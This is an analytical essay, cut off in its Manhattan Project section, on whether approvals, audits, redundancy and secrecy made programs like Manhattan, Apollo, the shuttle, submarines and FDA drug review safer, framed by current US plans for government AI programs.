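# Is bureaucratic friction a hidden safety mechanism in state technology megaprojects?

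## What is bureaucratic friction, and what would make it a safety mechanism?

Bureaucratic friction is any required step that slows a program and that its managers cannot skip at will, such as an approval, a record, a bidding rule, an audit or a report. Large state technology programs have a lot of it. Critics blame it for delays and costs, while defenders sometimes credit it with preventing disasters, and the usual response to a disaster is to add more. The history of such programs should provide evidence for or against both claims.

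Governments now want to build advanced AI quickly, and they repeatedly use the crash programs of the last century as a model. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 report "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both and thinks the nuclear analogy is misdirecting policy, because the government needs time to deal with AI's threats. The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and officials also compared it to Apollo (McKenzie, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, 2025). Genesis is an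 Energy Department program that aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. That goal is narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. In October 2026 President Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the country in the lead. It reports directly to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

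Washington is adding friction at the same time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has given leading AI developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models, and one of them would station government evaluators inside the companies. The practical choice is therefore which steps to keep, and a government AGI project, in which the state directed or owned the work, would face that choice from the first day.

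### Five kinds of friction

Complaints about bureaucracy tend to lump together steps that work in quite different ways. Five kinds matter for the programs compared here.

- Review layers: a person or board must approve before work goes on. Before each space shuttle launch, NASA managers had to certify at a flight readiness review that the vehicle was fit to fly.
- Procurement rules: the law constrains how a program buys things. US agencies must normally invite competing bids before they award a large contract.
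- Record-keeping: staff must document what they did and with what. A shipyard that builds US submarines keeps papers tracing critical hull fittings back to tests on the metal.
- Outside oversight: bodies that the program does not control, such as Congress, auditors, regulators or courts, examine its work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, publishes a yearly assessment of major weapons programs.
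- Secrecy rules: security officers limit who may know what. On the Manhattan Project they tried to confine each worker to the facts that the worker's own job required.

Secrecy slows work because it keeps colleagues from consulting each other, but it also excludes people who might have spotted a mistake. A program can therefore have a lot of friction and few checks on its safety. The Genesis order is a mild example. It requires user vetting, compliance with classification and export controls, and an annual report to the president, but it gives no reviewer the power to halt work on safety grounds.

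### Red tape

The everyday term for friction is "red tape", which scholars of public administration have struggled to define. Barry Bozeman's definition is the most influential. Its 2000 wording describes red tape as rules that remain in force and take effort to obey but "do not advance the legitimate purpose the rules were intended to serve" (quoted in Sa, 2017, *Research synthesis on red tape*). Bozeman had already distinguished rules "born bad", which never had a legitimate purpose, from good rules "gone bad", which lost theirs over time. Pérez (2022), in *Red Tape Literature in Public Administration*, traces that distinction to a 1993 article.

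Red tape in this sense is useless by definition, so nobody could ever discover that it prevents accidents. The open question is which rules count as red tape, and the definition gives no way to tell. Suppose a shipyard must file a certificate for each of 10,000 bolts, and one of them is defective. Nearly every certificate will look like waste to the clerk who files it. But the rule is red tape only if the certificate would have failed to expose the defective bolt, or if a less burdensome check would have exposed it too.

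Researchers ran into the same difficulty. Pérez writes that Sanjay Pandey and Gordon Kingsley found the distinction between useful and useless rules too hard to apply, and in 2000 they redefined red tape as managers' impression that burdensome rules hurt the organization. Surveys can measure that impression, but it is a poor guide to safety, because a board that stops a launch for an excellent reason may annoy the launch manager as much as one that stops it for no reason. According to Sa, Steven Kelman of Harvard also objects that studies too often compare self-reported red tape with another aspect of performance in a way that invites common-method bias, a false correlation that arises when both measures come from the same kind of source.

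Bozeman and Kingsley found in 1998 that more red tape went along with less willingness to take risks. A range safety officer might welcome that caution, though a research director would see it as harmful. The finding doesn't show which of them is right, because it concerns attitudes to risk rather than what happened afterwards.

In the 1977 book that opened the field, Herbert Kaufman observed that a rule that looks senseless to one person may be another's "sacred protection". The summary by Brookings, which reissued the book, lists tainted food and unfair labor practices among the things red tape guards against. A launch rule likewise looks different to the program manager, the crew and the people who live under the flight path. "Friction" is a more useful word here than "red tape" because it leaves open whether a step is useful, which can then be decided on evidence.

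### Three versions of the claim

The simplest version of the claim is that friction prevents accidents by design. Someone writes a rule to catch a particular fault, and the rule catches it. If this is right, the records should show cases where a check caught a fault, such as a rejected weld or a postponed launch, and removing a check should bring back the kind of failure it guarded against. A program could then keep its safety checks and drop its other procedures with little loss of safety.

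The "hidden" version holds that steps with some other purpose, such as getting a fair price or accounting to Congress, prevent accidents as a by-product. Delays could give engineers time to find a crack while lawyers negotiate a contract. The steps could also force disclosure, because a manager who must explain a design to an auditor has to write down its weaknesses, and others may read them. On this view, reformers who cut only "non-safety" rules would remove protection without knowing it. A rise in accidents after a program dropped procurement rules or reporting duties but kept its engineering reviews unchanged would be evidence for this version.

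The skeptical view is that friction only slows work. If so, competent engineers would have found the faults anyway, so programs that shed rules should have no more accidents than before. A stronger view is that friction also causes accidents, because paperwork distracts the people who should be checking the hardware, or because each signatory relies on the others to catch faults.

These versions can be true of different steps in the same program. A program might have a welding inspection that works as designed, a budget hearing that once exposed a hazard by luck, and a travel form that does nothing for safety.

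### The quarrel over procedure

The best-known recent attack on friction comes from administrative law. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) criticizes "proceduralism", the formal legal obstacles that a US agency must get past before it can act. Lawyers defend these obstacles by arguing that they keep powerful agencies legitimate and stop special interests from capturing them. Bagley calls this largely a myth, arguing that procedures serve both goals only indirectly and may make the problems worse.

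The most telling part of Bagley's argument is that people who want less regulation ask for more procedure. Congressional Republicans who wanted less regulation backed the Regulatory Accountability Act of 2017, which would have put major rules through an oral hearing with cross-examination. Opponents of the bill protested that it would stall even rules that might save many lives. Bagley responds that if extra procedure would do that, existing procedure may already be doing it. According to a Niskanen Center essay on the "abundance" movement, Bagley has since persuaded writers such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka, who want government to build more and faster.

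Procedure also has defenders. A review of Bagley's article on the law site Jotwell adds public participation to the standard reasons for it. Another essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues that well-designed procedure improves policy and checks autocracy, but that statutes passed since the 1960s have gone much too far. Bagley does not argue for unchecked power either. With fewer mandated procedures, Congress and the president could still restrain an agency, and any large organization adopts some procedures on its own. That last point matters for safety because a program with little friction need not be careless. Its managers may test everything twice, though they are also free to stop when the schedule slips.

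Neither camp's arguments carry over fully to rockets and reactors. The defenders are mostly talking about legitimacy and accountability, and a procedure could provide both without preventing any accidents. The agencies Bagley discusses often regulate hazards that already exist, so delay tends to prolong the danger. For example, babies go on drinking infant formula while a rule on it stalls. Delaying a rocket launch tends to postpone the danger instead, because the rocket and its crew stay on the ground.

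However, delay can lead to deaths outside a program when the program is meant to protect people. Examples include vaccine programs and the atomic bomb, which scientists urged the United States to build because they feared that Germany would get one first. An assessment of friction in such programs should count deaths caused by delay as well as any lives the friction saved.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

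Prevented accidents usually leave no evidence. If a board delays a launch and technicians replace a suspect valve, nobody learns whether the old valve would have failed. Occasionally someone tests the discarded part and finds it cracked. A documented case like that is about the best direct evidence that a delay helped prevent an accident, and it is much stronger than a program's statement that its reviews "ensure safety."

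Dangerous programs also attract more rules, so a simple comparison across government might well find that heavily regulated programs kill more people, even if the rules make them safer. Comparing a program's record before and after new rules can also mislead when the rules follow a disaster. The US Navy set up SUBSAFE, its program for certifying that submarines are watertight and can recover from flooding, after the loss of USS *Thresher* in 1963. The next few years would probably have looked better than that unusually bad moment even if the rules had done nothing.

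A short run of successes is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a spacecraft has a 1 in 100 risk of destruction on each flight. The chance that it completes 50 flights without a loss is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent. A vehicle too dangerous for any airline to be allowed to operate would therefore be more likely than not to have a clean record after 50 flights. The space shuttle flew 24 missions before the loss of *Challenger* on the 25th, and its managers took comfort from those successes.

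Finally, the programs differ in too many ways. The Manhattan Project had wartime urgency, enormous funds and materials that nobody had handled before, while the submarine force has repeated broadly similar operations for decades. With half a dozen cases, no statistical method can separate the effect of the rules from everything else. Changes within a single program are more informative, because at least some of the people and machines stay the same. Accident investigations are also more informative, because investigators can trace a fault through each review that missed it. But investigators know the outcome, and warnings similar to one that looks obvious after a crash may appear in the records of many flights that landed safely.

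### What counts as an accident, and the programs compared

In this comparison, an accident is an unintended event that kills or injures workers or crew, destroys a vehicle, or harms the public, including through contamination whose effects appear only years later. Near misses, in which one more failure or slightly worse luck would have caused such a loss, also count. Cost overruns and late deliveries are counted among the drawbacks of friction, not as accidents. The deliberate use of a weapon is not an accident, so the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki are excluded, however much they matter to a wider judgment of the Manhattan Project.

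The programs are these:

- The Manhattan Project (1942–1946) built the first atomic bombs for about $2 billion, with nearly 130,000 people at its peak. Its workers handled plutonium, enriched uranium and high explosives, often under secrecy that kept them from knowing what the materials were.
- Apollo (1961–1972) landed twelve astronauts on the Moon at a cost of about $25 billion and employed some 400,000 people at its height. Its crews depended on huge quantities of explosive propellant and on life support that had to work far from any rescue.
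- The space shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Two of its five orbiters broke up in flight, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, and fourteen people died.
- The US nuclear submarine force dates from the commissioning of USS *Nautilus* in 1954 and has since operated some two hundred boats. Each carries a reactor and a crew of around a hundred or more to depths where a failed pipe can sink it.
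- DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began in 1958 and spends about $4 billion a year through a staff of a few hundred. It mostly pays others to do early research, so much of the hazard lies in what people later build from the results.
- Several programs cut their own rules on purpose, among them NASA's low-cost planetary missions of the 1990s and the Pentagon's missile defense effort after 2002. Neither put a crew on board, so a failure typically cost a spacecraft or a missed target.

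## When does another review prevent an accident?

Most of these programs guarded against mistakes by giving more than one person or device the same job. The political scientist Martin Landau defended such overlap, which administrators have long regarded as waste, in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with an emergency landing he experienced as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is "a very redundant system" and is reliable because of it.

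In *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Lofgren traces the engineering idea of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how to build dependable machines from undependable parts. Installing several ordinary parts is usually far cheaper than making one part nearly perfect. If each part fails with probability f, and the failures are independent, all n parts fail together with probability fⁿ. Three parts that each fail one time in a hundred should all fail together about one time in a million.

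Landau was attacking the ideal of a government with no overlap. Lofgren's example of that ideal is the budgeting system that Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon in the 1960s. It was meant to expose duplicate projects, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, and replace them with a single best solution. This left no alternative if that solution turned out to be bad.

Overlap has survived anyway. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) lists 82 federal programs for teacher quality and more than a dozen agencies that share responsibility for food safety. He blames the committee system in Congress, where each committee protects its own jurisdiction, and thinks the redundancy arose "by accident rather than by design". Overlapping offices that nobody set up for safety might still act as a hidden safety mechanism by backing each other up, but only if they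 fail for different reasons, and nobody chose them with that in mind.

### Reviews in series and in parallel

Landau's backups deal with jobs that don't get done, but a reviewer can err either by letting something dangerous through (a wrongful approval) or by stopping something safe (a wrongful hold). In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz examined how an organization's structure compounds both mistakes. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project alone, so a project rejected by one can still be approved by another. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

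Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both wrongful approvals, where a vehicle that will fail is launched, and wrongful holds, where a flight that would have gone well is scrubbed. He then used it to study how NASA behaved before and after it lost the shuttle in 1986. Landau's advice to add redundancy is incomplete for such an agency, because the effect of another office depends on whether reviews run in series or in parallel. In series, every office must approve the launch, so another office makes a fatal launch less likely and a needless scrub more likely. In parallel, one approval is enough, so another office has the opposite effect. Two agencies with the same number of safety engineers could therefore be prone to opposite errors, depending on whether those engineers can stop a launch.

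Suppose reviewers err independently, each missing a dangerous fault with probability m and wrongly holding a safe design with probability h. If n reviewers work in series, so that all must approve, a dangerous design gets through with probability mⁿ and a safe one is held with probability 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. If they work in parallel, so that one approval is enough, a dangerous design gets through with probability 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ and a safe one is held with probability hⁿ.

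With m = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the results are:

| Arrangement | Dangerous designs approved | Safe designs held |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, one approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Three reviewers in series approve only a twenty-fifth as many dangerous designs as one reviewer does, but they hold back nearly three times as many safe ones. A majority vote among the three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, because independent reviewers seldom make the same mistake on the same design. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out how large such a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when each evaluation has a cost. For a rocket or a reactor, a majority vote is still a poor choice,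 since two managers could outvote the one engineer who had seen a crack. It would pass 13 times as many dangerous designs as requiring all three to approve.

These figures also help explain why people in a heavily reviewed program complain so much. If 1 design in 100 is dangerous, the unanimous panel stops about 27 of the 99 safe designs along with the dangerous one. About 96 percent of its holds are therefore needless, even though it catches almost every dangerous design.

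### How the protection disappears

Everything above assumes that reviewers fail independently. Suppose instead that they all miss the same 10 percent of dangerous faults, perhaps because they rely on one faulty test or all trained on an older machine. If a single reviewer still misses 20 percent overall, that reviewer must miss one in nine of the other faults (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2). Three reviewers in series then miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1 percent, which is nearly 13 times the 0.8 percent that the simple formula gives. Adding more reviewers, even a hundred, would not bring the rate below 10 percent.

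Hardware has the same problem. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner burst, and its debris disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no normal way to steer. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and the industry had thought losing all three was impossible. Adding more systems would not necessarily have helped, but routing one system's pipes away from the engine might have. The equivalent among reviewers is someone with different data, different training or a different employer.

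Reviewers also react to each other. If each of the three relaxes because two others will look, and the miss rate m rises from 0.2 to 0.6, together they miss 0.6³, or 21.6 percent, of flaws. One careful reviewer would miss 20 percent. The three do worse than one careful reviewer only if each misses more than about 58 percent, but much milder relaxation would still remove most of the benefit.

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed mathematically that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable when people free-ride on each other's effort. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) objected that earlier work on redundancy missed such problems because it treated agencies' behavior as fixed. Neither paper shows how often real reviewers relax enough to make a system less reliable.

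After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan used similar reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) to warn that this could reduce security in three ways. A single failure might defeat all the guards, guards might leave the work to each other, and people who felt well protected might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for the first two. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse. Overconfidence did not make the system backfire in the simulation.

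In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied to Sagan and suggested further drawbacks, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He reported some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that these effects had occurred at some US plants after the regulator ordered tighter security. But he pointed out that such arguments show only that someone should think carefully about the size of the force, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Likewise, the possibility that a check could backfire is a reason to measure how reviewers behave, but weak grounds for abolishing the check.

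### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Some technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully foresee. Some are also tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can understand it and step in. Perrow held that systems with both properties are bound to have accidents eventually, and he called these accidents "normal". He argued that adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

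Sagan tested that view on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*, a history with many alarming near misses. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military was less successful than people knew at the time but more successful than anyone should have expected. He attributed the problems he found to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

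Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organizations and credited their record to technical skill, constant attention to small problems and a good deal of duplication. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them. These researchers favor duplicate checks but are wary of bureaucratic rules, which they argue can stifle the people who know the equipment best and may have to work around a foolish rule in a crisis.

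*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, criticizes both camps. It argues that Perrow's classification does not match the accident record. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. The paper adds that engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept planes far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

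They accept Perrow's point that redundancy has limits, and cite the shuttle's rubber O-ring seals, where failure of the primary seal led to failure of the backup, and confidence in the backup encouraged managers to launch *Challenger* in the cold. They also count redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safer. It is usually better to remove the hazard, for instance by using a harmless material, simplifying the design or fitting connectors that only join the right way round. A program with such connectors could stop inspecting them for backwards installation without adding risk.

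Critics argue that the high-reliability researchers picked organizations with good records and assumed that whatever those organizations did explained the records. The cases were also unusually easy. La Porte and a co-author wrote that people in these organizations know "almost everything technical about what they are doing". Carrier landings changed slowly over decades, and the researchers observed them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. None of these conditions applied to the first atomic bomb or the first lunar landing.

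Even the most junior sailor on the deck of an aircraft carrier can wave off a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that the Navy can safely allow this because the sailor's decision can only move the plane toward a safe state, with little other traffic around for it to hit. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from another runway. The right to stop something is therefore most valuable where stopping is safe, and anyone designing a review should first find out whether it is.

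Leveson and colleagues also separate reliability from safety. The *Mars Polar Lander* crashed in 1999 although, as they tell it, every component did what its specification required. Deploying the legs produced a brief spurious signal, which the designers knew was normal. The programmers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. A reviewer of the legs and a reviewer of the software could both have been right to approve. Multiplying miss rates makes sense only when each reviewer can see the fault, and this fault lay in how the two parts interacted. Another reviewer of the legs would not have helped, but one person with authority over the whole descent might have caught the fault.

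### How costly must the accident be?

Even a review that works as intended is not always worth adding. If 100 of 10,000 designs are dangerous and the error rates are the same as before (m = 0.2, h = 0.1), a single reviewer passes 20 of the dangerous designs, and a second, independent reviewer catches 16 of those. But the first reviewer also passes 8,910 of the 9,900 safe designs, and the second wrongly holds 891 of those. The second review is therefore worthwhile only if an accident is at least 891/16, or about 56, times as harmful as a needless hold.

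In general, let p be the share of designs that are dangerous, A the cost of an accident and H the cost of a needless hold. A second review pays when

p × m(1 − m) × A > (1 − p) × h(1 − h) × H.

If a needless hold costs $1 million, a second review is worthwhile only if the accident would cost more than about $56 million. Losing a crewed spacecraft or a nuclear submarine would cost far more than that. A third reviewer, though, catches only about 3 of the 4 remaining dangerous designs while holding another 802 safe ones, so the accident must cost about 251 times as much as a hold. For a fourth, the ratio is about 1,128. If only 1 design in 1,000 is dangerous, the ratio for the second review rises to about 562. The shared blind spot described earlier would cut the second reviewer's catch from 16 to about 9 and raise the ratio from 56 to 100.

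This gives some support to both sides of the argument over friction. A second and third independent review are well justified in a program where an accident could kill the crew, but requiring a fifth signature to buy office chairs almost certainly costs more than it saves.

The calculation assumes that a hold ends the matter, but engineers usually answer the objection and resubmit, so a needless hold may delay a design by only weeks. It leaves out the benefit of designers preparing more carefully because they expect questions. It also leaves out the reviewers' time and the delay to designs that pass. The second reviewer has to look at all 8,930 designs that the first approved, and if each look causes a tenth of the loss that a needless hold does, the required ratio doubles to about 112. Nobody knows m, h or p for a reactor or a launch with much confidence. Estimating m, for example, requires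 a record of dangerous designs that reviewers passed, and a well-run program has few of those.

H includes any deaths that delay causes outside the program, such as those of patients waiting for a drug. The obvious way to reduce that harm is to keep the review and make it faster, but hurrying reviewers could change the miss rate.

### What hurry did to drug reviews

One of the few measured answers comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Critics had complained for years about how long approval took, and in 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for deadlines. By the late 1990s the agency aimed to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved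 by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008).

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the results in a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, it approved 97 within two months of the deadline. About 14 percent of those later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest a label can carry, compared with 3 percent of the other 216.

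The FDA disputed the data. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Carpenter acknowledged that nobody could point to a single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference. In July he published corrected figures after the FDA found errors, though he said the agency's own records also had errors. In the new count, which covered approvals through 2005, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction cut the gap from more than fourfold to threefold, and the new rates are based on only roughly 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

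*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data and showed that the deadlines affected when the agency approved drugs. For priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month, the deadline month, as in the fourth, and it dropped nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Approvals had not bunched this way before 1992. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The researchers suspected that the deadlines did their damage late in the review, when reviewers should have been settling warnings and plans for managing a drug's risks.

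In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables, other differences between drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added those variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Some confounding is plausible, because drugs approved early may be the easy cases. Those left at the deadline would then have had more problems however long the reviewers took.

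Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around deadlines that no law had set, such as the end of a month, the end of the year or the eve of a national holiday. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of approvals came in December, more than twice an even monthly share. Drugs approved in these rushes later had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. The pattern is consistent with regulators hurrying to meet internal targets. The difficulty of individual drugs explains it less well, because a drug's chemistry does not depend on the date, though companies may time their applications.

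The 2008 figures are weak evidence on their own, and the FDA raised serious objections to the follow-up. But together with the calendar evidence, the figures make it more likely than not that rushed reviewers miss more. If so, a program could keep every review and still lose much of the protection by shortening the time for each. Faster reviews might still be worthwhile for drugs. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that the deadlines could have done more good than harm overall, because many patients got effective treatments sooner.

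## Did the Manhattan Project's freedom from ordinary rules cost lives?

The Manhattan Project was under even more time pressure than the drug reviewers, and it could set aside many of the usual rules. A law passed in December 1941 let the Army negotiate war contracts without competitive bids. Congress funded the project under vague budget headings, and the War Department waited until 1944 to tell a few congressional leaders what the money was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who headed an inquiry into war spending, began asking about an enormous plant in Washington State. He stopped when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to.

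Other rules stayed in force. The official safety history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran most of the project, describes a safety program that cost about a dollar per employee per month. Contracts required major contractors to run an accident prevention program. Those with a thousand or more workers had to employ a full-time safety engineer, and a board investigated each fatal accident. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, set up a medical section. The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, brought its own cautious engineering practice.

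The Army also imposed strict secrecy. The District's safety engineers could not stop work. They advised the officers in charge of construction or operations, who were responsible for both safety and the schedule.

### The slow start

The project gained these freedoms only after two years of committees. President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that a uranium bomb might be possible. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, moved cautiously, and its first research grant was $6,000. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in a memorandum that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily. A British committee code-named MAUD judged a bomb feasible in 1941 and sent its findings to Washington, where Briggs locked them in his safe. The US National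 Academy of Sciences delivered a report on November 6, 1941, twenty months after the Frisch-Peierls memorandum by the dates in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021).

Historians have generally blamed Briggs for much of the delay, and a common guess is that the project lost about a year. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had prompted Einstein's letter, complained in May 1942 that nobody could tell whether America would be ready before German bombs destroyed its cities. That fear proved unfounded, because Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

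A bomb in 1944 might still have shortened the war, but an earlier crash program would not necessarily have produced one. Nobody showed that plutonium-239 fissions until March 1941, so in 1939 the Army would not have known that Hanford was worth building. The delay may have led to no deaths, or to far more than all the project's accidents did.

### The injury record

The District recorded 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries in about 548 million hours of work between January 1943 and June 1945. An injury counted as disabling if it killed the worker, left a permanent disability or kept the worker from returning the next day. Construction accounted for 54 of the deaths, plant operations for seven, and one was a government employee. The District put its injury rates 62 percent below those of private industry. The National Safety Council gave it an award for this record, according to the National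 Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014).

The 62 percent looks like an average of several measures. At national rates, the District calculated, it would have had 156 deaths, about 13,100 disabling injuries and 1.43 million lost workdays. Its actual totals were 60, 70 and 57 percent lower. Private industry was also a flattering comparison. The safety history gives rates for other War Department work too, and in 1944 they looked like this:

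| Rates per million hours worked, 1944 | Disabling injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan construction | 6.50 | 0.14 |
| Other new military construction (Corps of Engineers) | 10.51 | 0.33 |
| Private construction | 27.70 | 0.44 |
| Manhattan plant operations | 8.09 | 0.03 |
| Army Ordnance Department | 6.50 | 0.06 |
| Private manufacturing | 18.40 | 0.08 |

The Corps of Engineers was also building in a hurry, and its death rate was more than twice the Manhattan builders'. In operations, the project had fewer deaths than the Ordnance Department but more injuries. These comparisons don't show whether bidding rules protect workers, because the wartime law also exempted the other Army programs from those rules.

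Comparing contractors within the project is more informative, because they shared the same urgency and secrecy. In the first half of 1945, DuPont's operating staff at Hanford had 1.16 disabling injuries per million hours, about a sixth of the District average of 6.78. A small research contractor in Iowa had 48.99. It employed at most 185 people and had no safety engineer or experience in preventing industrial accidents. A generous leave policy inflated its count, but probably not by enough to explain a fortyfold gap.

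The District's records cover many sites besides Hanford and the uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and they include a fatal construction accident in Alabama. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Article on Deaths during the Manhattan Project* wrongly places all 62 deaths at those two sites. The records leave out Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, because Groves's office ran it directly. The foundation reports 24 deaths there between 1943 and September 1946. Some had little to do with work, including those of a child who drowned in a pond and people who died while driving or riding horses. But Los Alamos had only about 5 percent of the project's direct employees at the end of 1944, so its safety record was probably worse than the District's.

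Radiation killed very few workers quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the program in 1947, and its *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* lists 321 deaths from 1943 to 1975. Only six had nuclear causes, three from radiation and three from blast and flying debris. The commission's injury figures imply about 7 billion hours of work, which gives a rate of 0.05 deaths per million hours. The District's wartime rate was 0.11, though an unusually large share of its work was construction, the most dangerous ordinary work.

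These figures include almost no illness that took years to develop. Stafford Warren, the head of the medical section, thought "normal industrial practices were good enough" and wanted special standards only where radiation caused prompt, clear-cut biological changes, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Radiation can cause cancer decades later without any early sign. The section did take precautions, such as swabbing plutonium workers' noses and treating a reading of 100 counts per minute as evidence of exposure. But a worker who inhaled plutonium in 1945, went back to work the next day and died of cancer in 1970 would not appear in either figure.

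### Spare tubes at Hanford

DuPont's caution had its most famous success at Hanford's first reactor. The physicists who designed it called for about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers, who were used to chemical plants that didn't perform as calculated, insisted on room for 504 more, although some of the physicists thought this wasted time.

The reactor started up in September 1944, and within hours its power began to fade until the chain reaction stopped. Hours later the reaction restarted. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, identified the likely cause as xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons extremely well. Xenon built up while the reactor ran, until too few neutrons were left to sustain the reaction. The xenon then decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, which let the reaction start again. Operators filled the spare tubes with fuel, and the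 extra uranium supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon.

Nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons, so another review of the original design would probably have missed the problem. The spare tubes gave the design a margin against faults that nobody had identified. They prevented a delay but did not save lives, since a reactor that shuts itself down is not dangerous. The same caution did protect people when engineers applied it to the shutdown systems. Operators could drop 29 boron-tipped rods into the reactor to stop it, and if the rods stuck, they could flood it with a boron solution. The solution would probably have ruined the reactor, so engineers later replaced it with small boron balls, which they could recover.

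### What Oak Ridge was not told

Secrecy at Y-12, Oak Ridge's electromagnetic separation plant, kept workers from learning enough "to determine safe actions", according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12's environment, safety and health history*. Supervisors therefore told workers to do only what they had been taught, exactly as they had been taught to do it.

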